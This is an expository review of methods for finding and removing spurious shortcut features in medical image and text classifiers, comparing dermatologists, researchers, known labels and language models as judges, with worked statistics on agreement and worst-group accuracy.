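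DeGrave publishes no coefficient of agreement between the two dermatologists. He charts their results side by side and reports that they usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. This agreement is about totals, so they could still have disagreed about many individual pairs. Suppose one dermatologist noted a difference in hair in 10% of pairs and the other in 40%, both mostly in the benign version. They would agree on the attribute and its direction, but both would have marked at most 25% of the pairs that either marked, and kappa could be at most 0.29.

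The audit reports Cohen's kappa for agreement between each dermatologist and a classifier on which version looked more malignant, not for agreement between physicians. The values were generally positive, but they were negative for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images.

DeGrave attributes the differences partly to chance, since a person may or may not notice an attribute in a given image, and partly to the experts' backgrounds, such as when a specialist in dermatoscope images focuses on the lesion's traditional patterns. DeGrave acknowledges that other experts might have grouped the written descriptions differently. Such differences can arise easily. For example, the audit's first version describes one classifier as responding to "skin grooves or reticulation" around a lesion, while the thesis mentions only reticulation, a net-like pattern.

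### Checking what the dermatologists found

The researchers could easily test one attribute, pinker surrounding skin, without the generating network. The dermatologists had often noted it, in up to 42% of pairs for one classifier. Because the pink usually covered the whole picture, the researchers suspected a difference in lighting or colour balance. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and measured how each classifier's output changed. Making images pinker shifted the output of the academic classifier DeepDerm towards benign and that of the app Scanoma towards malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest average change in output was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

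This is good evidence that the dermatologists had identified something the classifiers used, but it covers only one attribute. A similar test of brightness was inconclusive because the results depended on which of three methods the researchers used to change it. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it could reflect either the lighting or the patient's skin colour. The first version of the audit presented the dermatologists' observation as an insight into why such classifiers perform worse on dark skin, but the thesis says the explanation remains unclear.

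Features that the dermatologists missed are harder to identify. Enouen and Galhotra listed seven known shortcuts in the same collection of dermatoscope images, including hair, rulers, ink markings, gel bubbles and dark corners. Only hair appears by name among the 45 attributes the dermatologists recorded for that collection, although a general entry for "artifacts" might cover some of the others. The five classifiers may not rely on rulers or ink. But some of the objects may hardly have appeared in only 100 photographs, and the generating network may have been bad at adding or removing them. DeGrave warns that the audit provides little evidence about rare features such as sutures, and that the method may be poor at changing the size of a lesion.

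DeGrave and colleagues did not remove any of the attributes from a classifier, so the dermatologists' findings cannot be compared with a change in accuracy. Stanford's institute for artificial intelligence, HAI, presents the audit as giving developers a chance to correct such problems, and suggests that it would also work in radiology and pathology.

### Disabling patches in a medical classifier

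A person can easily remove a concept from PIP-Net, the patch-based network whose concepts Enouen and Galhotra's students judged, by setting the concept's weight to zero. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied PIP-Net to fractures and skin cancer in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. They reported that the learned patches broadly matched medical classification standards and exposed problems such as text printed on X-rays, and that people could correct the model by disabling unwanted patches.

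The paper demonstrates a kind of repair but does not measure how reliably physicians choose what to repair. Text on an X-ray is an easy case because people can see that it isn't bone without medical training. But physicians might well disagree about a patch that shows the edge of an old, healed fracture.

The method also depends on the network learning usable patches. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested PIP-Net on 668 chest X-rays with 14 possible labels and got meaningful predictions for only two of them. For "no finding", the model scored a healthy X-ray higher than an unhealthy one about 84% of the time. For "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, the equivalent figure was 61%, where guessing would give 50%. For the other 12 labels, including pneumonia and collapsed lung, every measure was zero. A radiologist inspecting this model would have had almost no disease features to judge.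 *PIPNet3D* (2024), a later adaptation for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, may face different difficulties because it works with three-dimensional images.

### Features learned from medical text

Medical systems that work with text also learn features that a physician could judge. Bouchacourt and Brison (*Explanations that Transfer*, 2026) studied a system that searches medical literature for passages relevant to a question. They applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing network's numerical representations of each question and passage. They described each feature using the texts that activate it most strongly, the words typical of those texts, and a short topic label written by a language model. A good description should let a reader predict whether the feature will activate on a new passage.

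The researchers score the descriptions on this kind of prediction and also test them on five medical datasets not used for training. According to the paper's ethics statement, the work used only public datasets and no human subjects, so it offers no evidence about how well physicians interpret the features.

One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how a readable label could mislead a physician. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the active features included "quality of life", "kidney stones" and "pandemic impact". A physician might flag the last one because the question has nothing to do with a pandemic. Yet that feature also responded to the most relevant passage and not to an irrelevant one, so it helped to rank them correctly. It may respond to the effects of illness on people's lives in general, while its label describes only the most striking examples.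 The label's irrelevance to kidney stones would not justify removing the feature.

### Medical shortcuts without medical judges

People with technical training do much of the searching for shortcuts in medical models. DeGrave notes that several groups who built classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays published only one to three heatmaps each as a check, and did not involve medical experts in interpreting them.

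More systematic methods allow physicians to take part but do not require them. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends a procedure for finding and removing shortcuts and applies it to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. The workflow shows unusual images and concepts to "model developers and domain experts", without assigning the decision to either. The researchers are affiliated with technical institutes and universities, not hospitals, though a physician may still have looked at the results.

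The procedure makes a few human decisions go a long way. Someone identifies a small set of images that contain an artifact, such as a ruler. The program then uses these examples to find a direction **h** in the model's activations, as TCAV does, and gives every remaining image a score,

*s* = **h** · *a*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the model's activation vector for image *x*. A person inspects the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, after which the program calculates **h** again. Several rounds of this can find most of the affected images without anyone checking the whole dataset.

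Developers are probably good enough judges of whether rulers and plasters are spurious features. In some collections of skin images, plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a model may treat a plaster as evidence that a lesion is harmless. Anyone who sees this pattern can tell that it is a mistake. But if a developer mistook the blue-white veil of a melanoma for surgical ink, the program would collect more images with veils, and the next step would train the model to ignore a real sign of cancer.

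Pahde and colleagues also describe artifacts that are harder to classify. Unlike a scanner watermark, a dermatologist's pen mark has some medical meaning because it shows that someone found the lesion worth marking, but it does not cause the disease. Other artifacts, such as a slight colour shift between two scanners, have no specific location in the image. The model may also represent colours typical of lesions together with natural variation in skin tone. In that case, correctly flagging the feature does not provide a safe way to remove one without the other.

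### What medical training adds

Physicians' most useful knowledge may be about how patients and images come to look the way they do. A chest drain in an X-ray is strong evidence of a collapsed lung, so someone without medical training could reasonably mistake it for a valid sign. A physician knows that doctors insert the drain after finding the collapsed lung, so a model that relies on it will fail on patients who still need a diagnosis. Similarly, surgeons draw violet ink around moles they already intend to examine or remove. Both features are predictive in the training data, and only someone who knows the order of events can see the problem with using them.

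Medical training also corrects the rule that worked for birds, where Enouen and Galhotra's students had to mark patches that missed the object, such as bamboo forest. On skin, that rule would flag a pink rim around a mole and sun damage beside it, both of which can carry information about cancer. The dermatologists had the words to distinguish such signs from a pink cast over the whole photograph.

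But the same knowledge gives physicians more reasons to disagree. Someone who knows nothing about skin would probably flag brown spots outside the lesion. One dermatologist might flag them because no diagnostic guideline mentions them, while another might keep them because they indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. In their May 2023 audit, DeGrave and colleagues had found no dermatological literature showing that dermatologists commonly use attributes of the surrounding skin as signals. The later thesis makes an exception for brown spots, which might be sun damage, and cites a study in which sun-damaged skin surrounded melanomas more often than benign moles. By 2024, flagging the spots had therefore become doubtful, although the classifier had not changed.

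The physicians' sense of what looks malignant is also an unreliable guide to which model is better. Of the five classifiers, Scanoma's output best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which altered image looked more like a melanoma, but others distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions more accurately. A physician who approved models for using familiar signs might therefore choose a worse one. Familiar signs still matter, because a model can score well on a test collection by using a shortcut, but checking for them cannot replace testing the model on new patients.

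Some features may lie outside medical knowledge. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and race from X-rays, which DeGrave believes no physician has done. Researchers have only partly explained how networks predict sex and have found no clear basis for the predictions of race. Radiologists can't be expected to recognise a pattern that reveals race, or to know that a pneumonia model is using it. Machine-learning researchers can't recognise the pattern either, but they are more likely to suspect that a model can detect the make of a scanner or a small change in colour.

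The colour shift in the skin images shows how the two kinds of training can work together. The dermatologists noticed that the skin had turned pink and could say it was not the redness of inflammation. The researchers could then change the colour of 20,000 images and measure the effect. The two dermatologists did not have to agree on every image for either step, but if only one had noticed the pink, the researchers might never have thought to test it.

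## Simulated experts: known labels and language models

Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, so many researchers replace them with a program. Some programs flag spurious features using labels that the researchers already have, such as a record of which training images show a chest drain. These programs make no mistakes about the recorded shortcuts but cannot identify any others. Other programs ask a language model to judge each feature. The model can assess features that nobody anticipated, but its answers may be wrong.

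### Flags read off known labels

Early work on correcting models through their explanations often took the flags from masks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a model during training for being sensitive to any input that an expert had marked as irrelevant:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (*A*ᵢ*g*ᵢ)²

Here *A*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* (a pixel or a word) is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *g*ᵢ measures how much a small change in that input changes the model's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test, the researchers put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their program had drawn the squares, so it could also supply the masks.

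In *Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations*, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a network that had relied on areas outside the leaves in images of diseased sugar beet plants. A mask of the leaf tissue applies a plant scientist's rule, that only the leaf matters, to every image by flagging the areas outside the leaf.

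A simulated expert based on known labels is unaffected by fatigue, gives consistent answers and catches every shortcut that the researchers planted. It also targets the shortcut directly, whereas greedy pruning removes any feature whose removal raises test accuracy. But it can flag only what the labels record. The Waterbirds labels distinguish land from water, so a program using them would not flag a feature that responds to the cut edges around the pasted birds.

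### When the expert makes mistakes

An invented example shows how much assuming a perfect expert can overstate a repair method's performance. Suppose a bird classifier adds up the contributions of 10 core and 10 spurious features. Each core feature adds *v* points towards the right answer, where *v* is the share of the bird that is visible, from 0 to 1. In the group of images where the background misleads, each spurious feature takes away 2 points. The score for these images is 10*v* − 20, which is always negative, so the classifier gets the whole group wrong.

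A simulated expert flags exactly the 10 spurious features. Deleting them leaves a score of 10*v*, which is positive for any image that shows some of the bird. A person who misses 30% of the spurious features and wrongly flags 10% of the core ones leaves 3 spurious and 9 core features. The score is then 9*v* − 6, which is positive only if more than two thirds of the evidence is visible. The table's values hold if *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

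| Flags used for deletion | Score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10*v* − 20 | 0% |
| Simulated expert | 10*v* | 100% |
| Person who only misses spurious features | 10*v* − 6 | 40% |
| Person who only flags core features wrongly | 9*v* | 100% |
| Person who makes both mistakes | 9*v* − 6 | 33% |

This person is a fairly good judge. Seven of the eight flags are right, and kappa between the person's decisions and the known labels is 0.60. But if only 10 of 150 features were spurious, the same error rates would give 7 correct flags and 14 wrong ones.

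The missed features cause nearly all the harm here because deletion leaves them in place. They might barely affect a reweighting method like CBDebug, for the reasons given for Waterbirds, and the wrongly flagged core feature would harm it more.

A developer who compares the two methods using perfect flags could therefore choose the wrong one. If reweighting reached 80% with perfect flags, deletion would beat it with 100%. With the person's flags, however, deletion would fall to 33%, while reweighting might stay near 80%. The same problem affects the choice of settings such as λ, because a strong penalty does little harm when every flag is right but can suppress useful evidence when some are wrong.

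Developers can make a simulated expert more realistic by adding random mistakes, but the simulation is probably still too optimistic, because people tend to make mistakes about the same features. Several physicians might all wrongly approve "low bone density" in a pneumonia model, and a majority vote would not correct them, though it would usually correct random mistakes.

### SHIFT, with people as judges

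Judgments in one task, called SHIFT, have come from people, known labels and a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

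Sparse autoencoders divided the model's activations into many thousands of features, far too many to inspect. To shorten the list, the researchers estimated what would happen to the classifier's error on a biography *x* if they set a feature to zero:

effect = *m*(*x* with the feature at zero) − *m*(*x*)

where *m* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Computing this exactly for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it from the gradient of *m* at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They kept the 67 features with large effects.

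The researchers themselves then inspected all 67 features, looking at the passages of general text that activated each one most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 (82%) irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They flagged a far larger share than the ImageNet crowd workers did (12.6%), but all 67 were features that influenced a classifier trained on a perfect shortcut.

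The table gives accuracy in percent. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier labels a man a professor or a woman a nurse. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on this measure.

| Treatment | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Researchers remove 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
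| Same, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Gender labels select 55 features | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Gender labels select 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers also tried to judge ordinary neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even a program that knew everyone's gender did poorly with neurons. The neurons probably mix gender with real evidence, as many features in FIND did.

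The row in which gender labels select 55 features directly compares people with a simulated expert, a program that removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. Marks and colleagues call this a "skyline", meaning an approximate ceiling, and conclude from the equal profession accuracies that their own judgements were highly informative. On the worst group, their judgements did 13 points better than the program. The program measured only how much a feature contributed to recognising gender, so it could remove one that also carried information about profession, whereas the researchers asked whether each feature was relevant to the task. A simulated expert based on known labels can therefore do worse than human judges.

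The judges in this experiment had chosen the dataset and knew that the shortcut was gender, although Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing in advance what it is. Marks and colleagues report no second, independent set of judgements, so it is unknown whether another researcher would have removed the same 55 features.

Later studies have repeated the task both with and without human judgement. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used known labels to select the features, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a separate set of biographies. Marks and colleagues had no such feedback when they decided when to stop removing features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method to shorten the list of features, but again picked out the gender features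 by hand.

### SHIFT, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. Their reasoning was that a good autoencoder should put gender and profession into different features, so that removing the gender features repairs the classifier. They first ranked features by

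attribution = (**d** · **P**)(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

where **d** is the direction the feature adds to the activations, **P** contains the classifier's weights, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the concept. A feature ranks high if the classifier is sensitive to it and it distinguishes the two kinds of text.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, could then replace the human judge. Its prompt contained five passages that activated the feature, the five words the feature promoted most, and four worked examples. The model scored how strongly the feature related to each concept, such as "gender" or "nurse", from 0 to 4, but did not have to decide whether the feature was spurious. The researchers removed the features that it scored as unrelated to the concept they wanted to keep.

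With this approach, the researchers explicitly chose which signal to keep, and they did not always choose profession. The classifiers built on a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, relied mainly on profession despite the biased training data. For those classifiers, Karvonen and colleagues treated profession as the unwanted signal and removed it to improve recognition of gender.

To check the judge model, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at those where the model disagreed, and revised the prompt. After the revision, kappa between the model and the hand labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The researchers considered this sufficient because they regarded values above 0.4 as reasonable. If half the examples were related to the concept, those kappas would mean that the model and the researchers still disagreed on 28% of examples for gender and 21% for profession.

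Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers appear to have measured agreement on the same 60 examples they had used to improve the prompt. With so few examples, each kappa is also uncertain by at least plus or minus 0.2. There is also no figure for agreement between two people doing the same task. If two researchers also reached only 0.5, the model would be about as good a judge as either of them.

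Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the model tended to score related features as 0. When the concept to keep is profession, this mistake deletes a core feature. They reduced the risk by counting any score of 1 or more as related, although the prompt reserved 1 for features with no direct relation to the concept.

They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the removals achieved:

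score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with unbiased training − original accuracy)

On this scale, the 55 features removed by Marks and colleagues would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. For the classifiers built on Pythia-70M, the best result with any autoencoder was an increase in profession accuracy from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. These are the best of many results, so they don't show how well the language model's flags worked on average.

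The scores with and without the language model correlated at 0.81. Each point in that correlation is an autoencoder, so it shows that the two procedures ranked autoencoders similarly, not that the language model judged individual features well. The correlation may even mean that the language model made little difference. Karvonen and colleagues say that the version without it takes seconds and is simpler and cheaper, but that using the language model gives more confidence that the removed features are interpretable.

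*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this test called Spurious Correlation Removal. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, the test trains a classifier to predict gender from known labels and removes the features that contribute most to that prediction. Marks and colleagues judged the features by hand, and a language model's judgement later became an optional step. *SAEBench* seems to have settled on using the labels instead, which takes less work.

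In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited the suite by checking how much each score varied across repeated tests of the same autoencoder, whether it tracked quality in artificial cases with a known answer, and whether it distinguished different stages of training. Spurious Correlation Removal failed more than one of these checks at its standard settings, and he advises against using it to evaluate autoencoders. Some of the variation a study attributes to feature quality may therefore come from the test itself.

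### Claude Opus 5.5 and chest drains

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire gave a newer language model a medical task. They trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. The 1,152 training images came from 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and 576 with neither. An automatic detector produced the drain labels, so some of the "known" labels may be wrong.

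Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract 12,288 features from the activations of an existing X-ray network. They kept the 120 that best separated images with and without pneumothorax and sent Claude Opus 5.5 one request per feature. Each request contained the five training X-rays that activated the feature most, with the responsible areas highlighted. It did not include drain labels or indicate whether the feature predicted disease or health. The model returned scores from 0 to 10, a category, a short description and its confidence.

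Fel and colleagues used two prompts. In the first, they stated that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the second, they asked how spurious the feature was without mentioning drains, but they still gave a strong hint by listing "medical devices or hardware" among the possible spurious cues, along with image borders and printed text.

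With the tube prompt, 24 features scored at least 8 and fell into the category for drains and tubes. With the general prompt, 38 features scored at least 8, including some that responded to heart-monitor leads, text and the edges of the image. Only 18 features were on both lists.

A drain is the kind of cue the general prompt describes, so almost all of the 24 should have been among the 38, but six were missing. The two lists have a raw agreement of 78%, a flag overlap of 18/44 = 0.41 and a kappa of 0.44. Asking the same model a different question about the same pictures produced about as much disagreement as Karvonen and colleagues found between a language model and people. Part of the difference was intended, since the general prompt covered more than tubes.

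Fel and colleagues did not simply delete the flagged features. They used them to find out how the network represents a drain, in these steps:

1. They took 600 other X-rays, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and scored each image by how strongly it activated the flagged features.
2. Among the images with pneumothorax, and separately among those without, they kept the 40% with the highest scores and the 40% with the lowest.
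3. They paired high-scoring with low-scoring images, which gave 240 pairs, and averaged the differences between their activations. The average is a direction that should represent the drain.
4. They added further directions along which the differences varied most, such as those for drains on different sides of the chest.
5. They trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on any of these directions.

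Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training on the biased images and 56.0% after training on balanced images. Fel and colleagues report that several versions of their method, using the language model's flags, matched or exceeded the result from balanced images. The two sets of flags performed similarly, and eight directions worked better than one.

The two lists are a useful test of noisy flags because they gave similar results despite overlapping by only 0.41. The direction derived from each list captured about 98% of the length of the direction calculated from the drain labels. Averaging over hundreds of images evidently smoothed out many differences between the lists, much as Enouen and Galhotra had argued for the students' word lists. The differences would have mattered more if the features had been deleted directly.

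The evidence that the flags worked is weaker than the comparison with balanced training suggests. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% in a group that small has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a small advantage over it could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 56% is also barely better than guessing between two answers, so none of these classifiers would be useful in a hospital.

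The procedure also depended on drain labels more than the word "autonomous" implies. The language model was not given them, but the researchers needed them to assemble the 600 balanced images and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on another 100 patients. A hospital that had never thought of drains would have neither labelled set. If all its pneumothorax cases had drains, comparing images within the pneumothorax group would reveal much less about drains.

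The account of the experiment does not mention a radiologist checking the scores or descriptions. A check would matter less for a feature described as a "chest drain" than for findings that accompany pneumothorax without being part of it, such as air trapped under the skin of the chest. The general prompt included an instruction to treat such findings as spurious, but a radiologist might regard some of them as legitimate evidence.

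### A 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74

Some studies compare a language model with people. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to test how easy sparse autoencoder features were to interpret. For each feature, a language model wrote a short description based on 15 texts that activated it. GPT-5-mini then used the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. The feature's score was the share of correct predictions.

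Three annotators recruited at a university repeated this procedure for 30 features to validate it. They wrote their own descriptions and made 450 predictions each. Their only stated qualification was high-school-level English. They were not asked whether a feature was spurious.

| Annotator | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
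| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

Rare positive answers alone do not explain the high match rate. In the example Jin and colleagues print, about a third of the new texts fit the feature's description. At that rate, a 97.3% match would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

The correlation is lower because it measures whether GPT-5-mini and a person give high and low scores to the same features. Most features in the study scored well, with averages around 92%, so a single different prediction can change a feature's rank. Suppose a person gets all 15 predictions right for 20 features and 14 right for another ten, and GPT-5-mini differs from the person on 12 of the 450 predictions, a match rate of 97.3%. If those differences lower eight of the perfect scores by one and raise four of the others by one, the correlation is only 0.19. If the person's scores had ranged widely from 0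 to 15, the same 12 differences would have left the correlation close to 1.

A match rate is informative if each prediction counts separately, but the correlation is more relevant to an engineer who removes every feature above some score, because the model then needs to rank features as people would, especially near the cutoff. The values for individual annotators range from 0.63 to 0.86, which shows how much a validation with only one person could depend on who that person was.

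Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5 as the judge instead of GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder, so the results don't depend much on which of the two is the judge. But models from the same company may share mistakes, so this check can't replace the comparison with people.

### Testing whether a language model can replace people

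None of these comparisons sets a standard for when a language model is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three human annotators, and Calderon and colleagues recommend that they judge 50 to 100 items. For spurious features, the test would work as follows.

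1. Three or more people and the language model independently judge the same features.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each feature, they calculate how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. The model gets a point if its agreement is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
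4. Over all the features, the researchers calculate the share on which the model got a point, *M*, and the share on which the person did, *H*. The model wins against that person if a statistical test shows that *M* > *H* − ε.
5. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose radiologists A and B and the model flag a feature, but radiologist C does not. With A set aside, the model and A both agree with B but not with C, so each gets a point. With C set aside, the model agrees with both A and B while C agrees with neither, so only the model gets a point.

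The allowance ε reflects the time and money that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test requires at least three people because, with only two, the standard each time would be a single person's opinion.

This test is also unreliable when flags are rare. Suppose three radiologists judge 120 features and all flag the same 12, while a program flags nothing. On the other 108 features, the program and the radiologist each get a point. On the 12 flagged features, only the radiologist does. So *M* is 0.90 and *H* is 1.00, a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.03. This is clearly below the allowance of 0.2, so the program passes against all three radiologists even though it found no spurious features.

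Researchers could prevent this by counting only features that at least one person or the model flagged. The useless program would then lose on every feature. To have enough flagged features for the statistical test, they would need a longer list or a sample chosen to contain more of them. Reporting positive agreement between the model and each person would also be sensible.

Passing the test would show that the model is an acceptable substitute for the three radiologists, but its flags could still be wrong. If all three radiologists overlook a feature that reveals the make of the scanner, a model that correctly flags it will score lower.

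The 120 features in the X-ray study would be enough for a first attempt. At the crowd workers' pace of 45 seconds per judgement, each radiologist would need an hour and a half.
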